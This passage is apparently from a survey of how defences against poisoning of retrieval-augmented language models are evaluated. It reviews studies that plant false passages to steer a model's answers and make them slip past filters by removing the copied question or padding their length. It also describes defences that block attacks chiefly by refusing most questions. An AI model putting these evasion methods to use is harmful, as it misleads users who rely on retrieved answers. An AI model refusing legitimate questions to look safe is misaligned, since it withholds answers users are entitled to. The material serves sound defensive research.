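The choice of model to write the false passages mattered almost as much. PoisonedRAG succeeded for 97% of Natural Questions queries in the original experiments but only 62% in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, which used the original code. The benchmark used GPT-4o mini to write the false passages. With GPT-4.1, the rate rose to 84%. Zhang and colleagues kept the weaker model partly because it cost about $10 per collection instead of $96.

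The similarity formula had an even larger effect on two attacks that use trigger words. Phantom blocked 0% of Natural Questions queries when the retriever used cosine similarity and 97% when it used the dot product. BadRAG's rate rose from 35% to 81% with the same change. A success rate for either attack would mean little without knowing which formula the retriever used.

### Filters that may only recognise a copied question

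Tests of defences can have the opposite problem, with poisoned passages that are too easy to recognise. A filter can do well against PoisonedRAG just by detecting the question copied into the poisoned passages. In an October preprint, *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) checked 21 published evaluations of defences for this flaw.

Eight of the 21 verifiably used passages that contained the question word for word. Five used passages with another giveaway, such as repeated text or an unusual length. Two used passages without the question, and Kumar and Sahaym could not tell which kind the other six used. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold they used. The table shows Kumar and Sahaym's findings for defences described earlier.

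| Defence | Giveaway in the poisoned passages | False-positive rate given |
|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | Copied question | No |
| TRIS | Copied question | No |
| RAGForensics, RAGOrigin | Copied question | Yes |
| RADAR | Text repeated five times | No |
| RobustRAG | Text repeated five to ten times | Not applicable, as it removes no passages |
| RAGuard | Unknown | Yes |
| FilterRAG | Unknown | No |

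Kumar and Sahaym tested PoisonedRAG's published poisoned passages for Natural Questions with and without the copy of the target question that each one contains. Without the copy, 93% of the passages still reached the top ten for their target question. But RAGuard, which flags passages with unusual perplexity or similarity, missed 76.3% of the poisoned passages, up from 19.1% with the copy included. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and its false-positive rate stayed at about 6%.

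A baseline detector that does little more than check whether a passage contains the question caught every original PoisonedRAG passage and flagged only 2.5% of clean ones, better than RAGuard on both counts. When the question was removed from the poisoned passages, the detector missed 88% of them. A high detection rate on the original passages is therefore no evidence that a filter recognises anything about them besides the question.

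Removing the question hardly affected TrustRAG's clustering stage, which missed none of the planted passages before and 7% after, because it relies on the similarity of the five passages planted for each question. However, its high removal rate overstates its usefulness. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's published code on the top five results, all five were poisoned for 86 of 100 questions, and the filter deleted everything for 84, leaving the generator with no evidence. Zhang and colleagues found in TrustRAG's logs that it often deleted all the retrieved passages even when none were poisoned.

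### How a good ranking can hide a failed threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a filter also needs a threshold. Suppose a filter removes every passage that scores above 0.5. If three poisoned passages score 0.97, 0.95 and 0.92, and all the clean ones score below 0.1, the filter catches all three. Now suppose that rewording the poisoned passages lowers their scores to 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. The AUROC is still 1 because they still rank above every clean passage, but the filter catches none of them.

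RAGuard failed differently, because its ranking also got worse. A detector that Kumar and Sahaym trained themselves is the clearest real example of a threshold failing while the ranking stays good. On a medical collection where the poisoned passages were shorter than the clean ones, it caught every poisoned passage with no false positives. Kumar and Sahaym then added shuffled words to the poisoned passages to match the length of the clean ones. The AUROC fell only to 0.953, but at the same threshold the detector missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages.

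The detector had learned to treat short texts as suspicious, so the added length made a passage look safe. When Kumar and Sahaym retrained it without length as an input, it missed only 2.6%. Lowering the threshold would also have helped, since the original detector missed 32.1% at a false-positive rate of 5%. But no threshold would have helped once they removed the copied question as well as the difference in length, because the detector then ranked passages no better than chance (AUROC 0.503).

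The filler used to lengthen the passages can also distort the result. RAGuard missed 51.9% of the passages when the filler was ordinary medical sentences but none when it was shuffled words, because shuffled words raise a text's perplexity. Kumar and Sahaym reported a similar failure of a perplexity filter as the main result of an earlier draft, but withdrew that claim after testing shuffled words.

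They list several other limits. Each test used 40 questions, one retriever, no reranker and a corpus of 21,000 to 34,000 documents. They reimplemented most of the defences, and their version of RAGuard missed more passages than Cheng and colleagues reported for the original, even with the question included. For three of the four corpora, they generated the poisoned passages from templates, which made some of them easier to detect. A perplexity filter missed only 6% of the medical passages generated this way, but it missed all of PoisonedRAG's published passages.

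Kumar and Sahaym also propose judging a set of poisoned passages in advance by how many contain the question and how many have a typical length for the corpus. These two measures helped predict which corpora would produce near-perfect detection, but their predictions were in the wrong direction for 40 of 90 combinations of corpus, attack and defence. Kumar and Sahaym do not recommend their detector as a defence, and an attacker who adapted to it got 97.7% of the passages past it.

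These limits matter less for the comparison of RAGuard with and without the copied question, because everything else stayed the same. The exact miss rates may not apply to a corpus of millions of documents.

### The same questions under four conditions

A defence can stop some false answers and cause others. To count both, *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026), another October preprint, tests every question four times, using a clean and a poisoned corpus, each with and without the defence. The table shows how many of 100 HotpotQA answers contained the attacker's chosen answer. Llama-3-8B generated the answers, and the attacker planted one passage per question.

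| Corpus | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| Poisoned | 60 | 60 |

The two totals of 60 hide 40 changes. TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others. Dahal and Xiong define the net reduction N and the change on the clean corpus H as:

N = prevented − introduced = 20 − 20 = 0

H = 29 − 17 = 12

Dahal and Xiong also calculate N + H, which measures how much the defence reduces the effect of poisoning. Without TrustRAG, poisoning raised the number of answers containing the attacker's answer by 43, from 17 to 60. With TrustRAG, it raised the number by 31, from 29 to 60. The increase was 12 smaller with TrustRAG only because more answers from the clean corpus already contained the attacker's answer. Dahal and Xiong therefore advise against using this measure alone.

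### Mentioning a false answer and endorsing it

A text search for the attacker's answer cannot distinguish responses that assert it from responses that warn against it. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 changed responses. They confirmed 16 of the 20 cases where TrustRAG appeared to prevent the false answer, but only six of the 20 where it appeared to introduce it. In the other 14, TrustRAG's response mentioned the false answer but questioned or rejected the evidence for it.

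GPT-4o mini then judged whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer. TrustRAG reduced the number of endorsements from 35 to 11. The judge was uncertain about nine responses without TrustRAG and ten with it. Even if all ten were endorsements, the total with TrustRAG would be 21, still well below 35.

The scoring method also changed which defence looked better. On Natural Questions with one poisoned passage, the attacker's answer appeared in 46 responses from TrustRAG and 42 from a version of RobustRAG's keyword vote. The judge found that seven of the TrustRAG responses endorsed that answer, compared with 20 from the keyword vote. A third defence, which only told the generator to be cautious about unreliable evidence, increased endorsements from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

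The judge was less reliable on correctness than on endorsement. In a sample of 100 responses, human reviewers agreed with 64 of its 69 clear verdicts on endorsement, but with only 50 of its 68 clear verdicts on correctness. It gave no clear verdict on the correctness of 147 of TrustRAG's 200 answers to clean HotpotQA questions. The experiments therefore indicate that TrustRAG reduces false answers, but they don't show whether it preserves correct ones. Dahal and Xiong also adapted the defences to a common system instead of reproducing them exactly.

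A small software error can make an attack look less successful than it was. In one study, an early version of the program saved only the first line of each response from the keyword vote. With one poisoned passage, the attacker's answer appeared in 23 of the shortened HotpotQA responses and 60 of the complete ones. With five poisoned passages, the counts were 26 and 91.

### One poisoned passage or five

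A defence may work against one poisoned passage and fail against several, or the reverse. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for unusual gaps between the scores of retrieved passages, with its threshold set to flag about 1% of clean searches. On HotpotQA, it caught 59 of the 60 cases in which one poisoned passage produced the attacker's answer. With five poisoned passages per question, it caught none of 96.

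With five planted passages, all of the top five results were poisoned and probably had similar scores, which would leave no gap for the detector to find. The result on Natural Questions was less extreme, at 32 of 64 cases with one passage and one of 92 with five. TrustRAG showed the opposite pattern on HotpotQA. It did not reduce the number of responses containing the attacker's answer when one passage was poisoned, but reduced it from 96 to 32 when five were. If a study tested only one of these passage counts, its choice could determine which defence ranked higher.

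### Answers that need a true and a false passage

Some false answers might require the generator to combine a planted passage with a genuine one. Suppose a genuine page names a film's director, and a planted passage gives a false birthplace for that person. Neither passage alone answers "Where was the film's director born?", but together they lead to the false birthplace.

Dahal and Xiong use a split-knowledge test to look for such cases. The generator answers the question under four conditions: with both the genuine and the planted passage in the context, with only the genuine one, with only the planted one, and with neither. The other passages stay the same. A case counts as strict if the attacker's answer appears only when both passages are present.

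The attack produced the attacker's answer on 27 of the 311 HotpotQA questions designed for the test, and only seven of those cases were strict. In 17 of the 27, one planted passage produced the false answer by itself. The retriever returned both passages for only 149 of the questions, which limited the attack. There were two strict cases with BGE as the retriever and none with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the generator.

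The test is therefore more useful for finding out why an attack worked than as evidence of a serious new threat. It also shows why removing the intended cases is not enough. TrustRAG eliminated six of the seven strict cases but introduced the attacker's answer into 20 other responses, raising the total number of responses containing it from 27 to 37. These responses were counted by text matching, so some of the 37 may mention the false answer only to reject it.

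### Refusals counted as successful defence

A system that refuses to answer cannot give the attacker's answer, so refusals lower the attack success rate. A November 2026 thesis on British building regulations examined this effect. Without a defence, attacks using five planted passages per question succeeded for 22% of 150 questions. A system that refused three-quarters of all questions at random would cut that to 5.5% without recognising any poisoned passages.

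He tested seven combinations of three defences: a filter that admits only documents on an approved list, a check of the knowledge graph, and a check of each answer against its cited sources. Six combinations met his target for reducing attacks. But those that included the answer check refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and accuracy on the clean corpus fell by as much as 74 percentage points. In the main experiments, the answer check never detected a contradiction between an answer and its sources. The system withheld answers only because the check could not confirm them.

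The approved list caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the configuration tested. It removed all unlisted documents without assessing their content, so its success is not evidence that it can detect false claims.

### Fifty poisoned passages among half a million

As with the admission gate, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones when poisoned passages are rare. Suppose a system retrieves 500,000 passages a day, 50 of them poisoned, and its filter catches 95% of poisoned passages but wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Each day, the filter would flag about 5,000 clean passages and about 48 poisoned ones.

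| Passages | Retrieved per day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 50 | 47.5 |
| Clean | 499,950 | 4,999.5 |

The filter blocks about 5,000 clean passages a day, and only 47.5 of its 5,047 alarms, or 0.94%, are real. In general, if π is the poisoned share, t the share of poisoned passages caught and f the false-positive rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

If half the passages were poisoned, 99% of the same filter's alarms would be real. Many tests are closer to this. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, 9% to 75% of the passages the filters assessed were poisoned. At the 6.5% false-positive rate they measured for RAGuard on Natural Questions, a filter would block about 32,500 clean passages a day in this example.

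For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500 clean passages. If a filter flagged none of n clean passages in a test, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing a rate this low would take at least 32,000 clean passages. Kumar and Sahaym set most of their thresholds using no more than 200.

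The harm from false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. At five passages per question, the 5,000 blocked passages would affect about 4,900 of 100,000 questions a day if they were spread at random. If the system only removed the blocked passages, most of those questions would still have four others. If it refused to answer whenever it raised an alarm, it would leave about 4,900 questions unanswered to stop at most 50 attacks.

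### What a sound evaluation must report

Kumar and Sahaym propose six reporting rules, and Dahal and Xiong and He make further recommendations. Together with the base-rate calculation, they suggest that an evaluation should include:

- The poisoned passages exactly as inserted, including how many there are per question, how many contain the question and how their lengths compare with those of clean passages.
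- The results after removing each giveaway separately, and the share of altered passages that the retriever still returns with the false claim intact.
- The miss and false-positive rates at the threshold an operator would use, alongside the AUROC. Comparisons between detectors should use the same false-positive rate.
- The expected number of real and false alarms per day at a realistic share of poisoned passages.
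- The numbers of correct answers, attacker's answers and refusals on clean and poisoned corpora, with and without the defence.
- The scoring method and, for a model judge, how often it was uncertain and how often it agreed with people.
- The results for one and for several poisoned passages per question and, if a defence has several layers, for every combination of them.
- The corpus size, the number of gold passages per question, the similarity formula and the models that wrote the passages and the answers.
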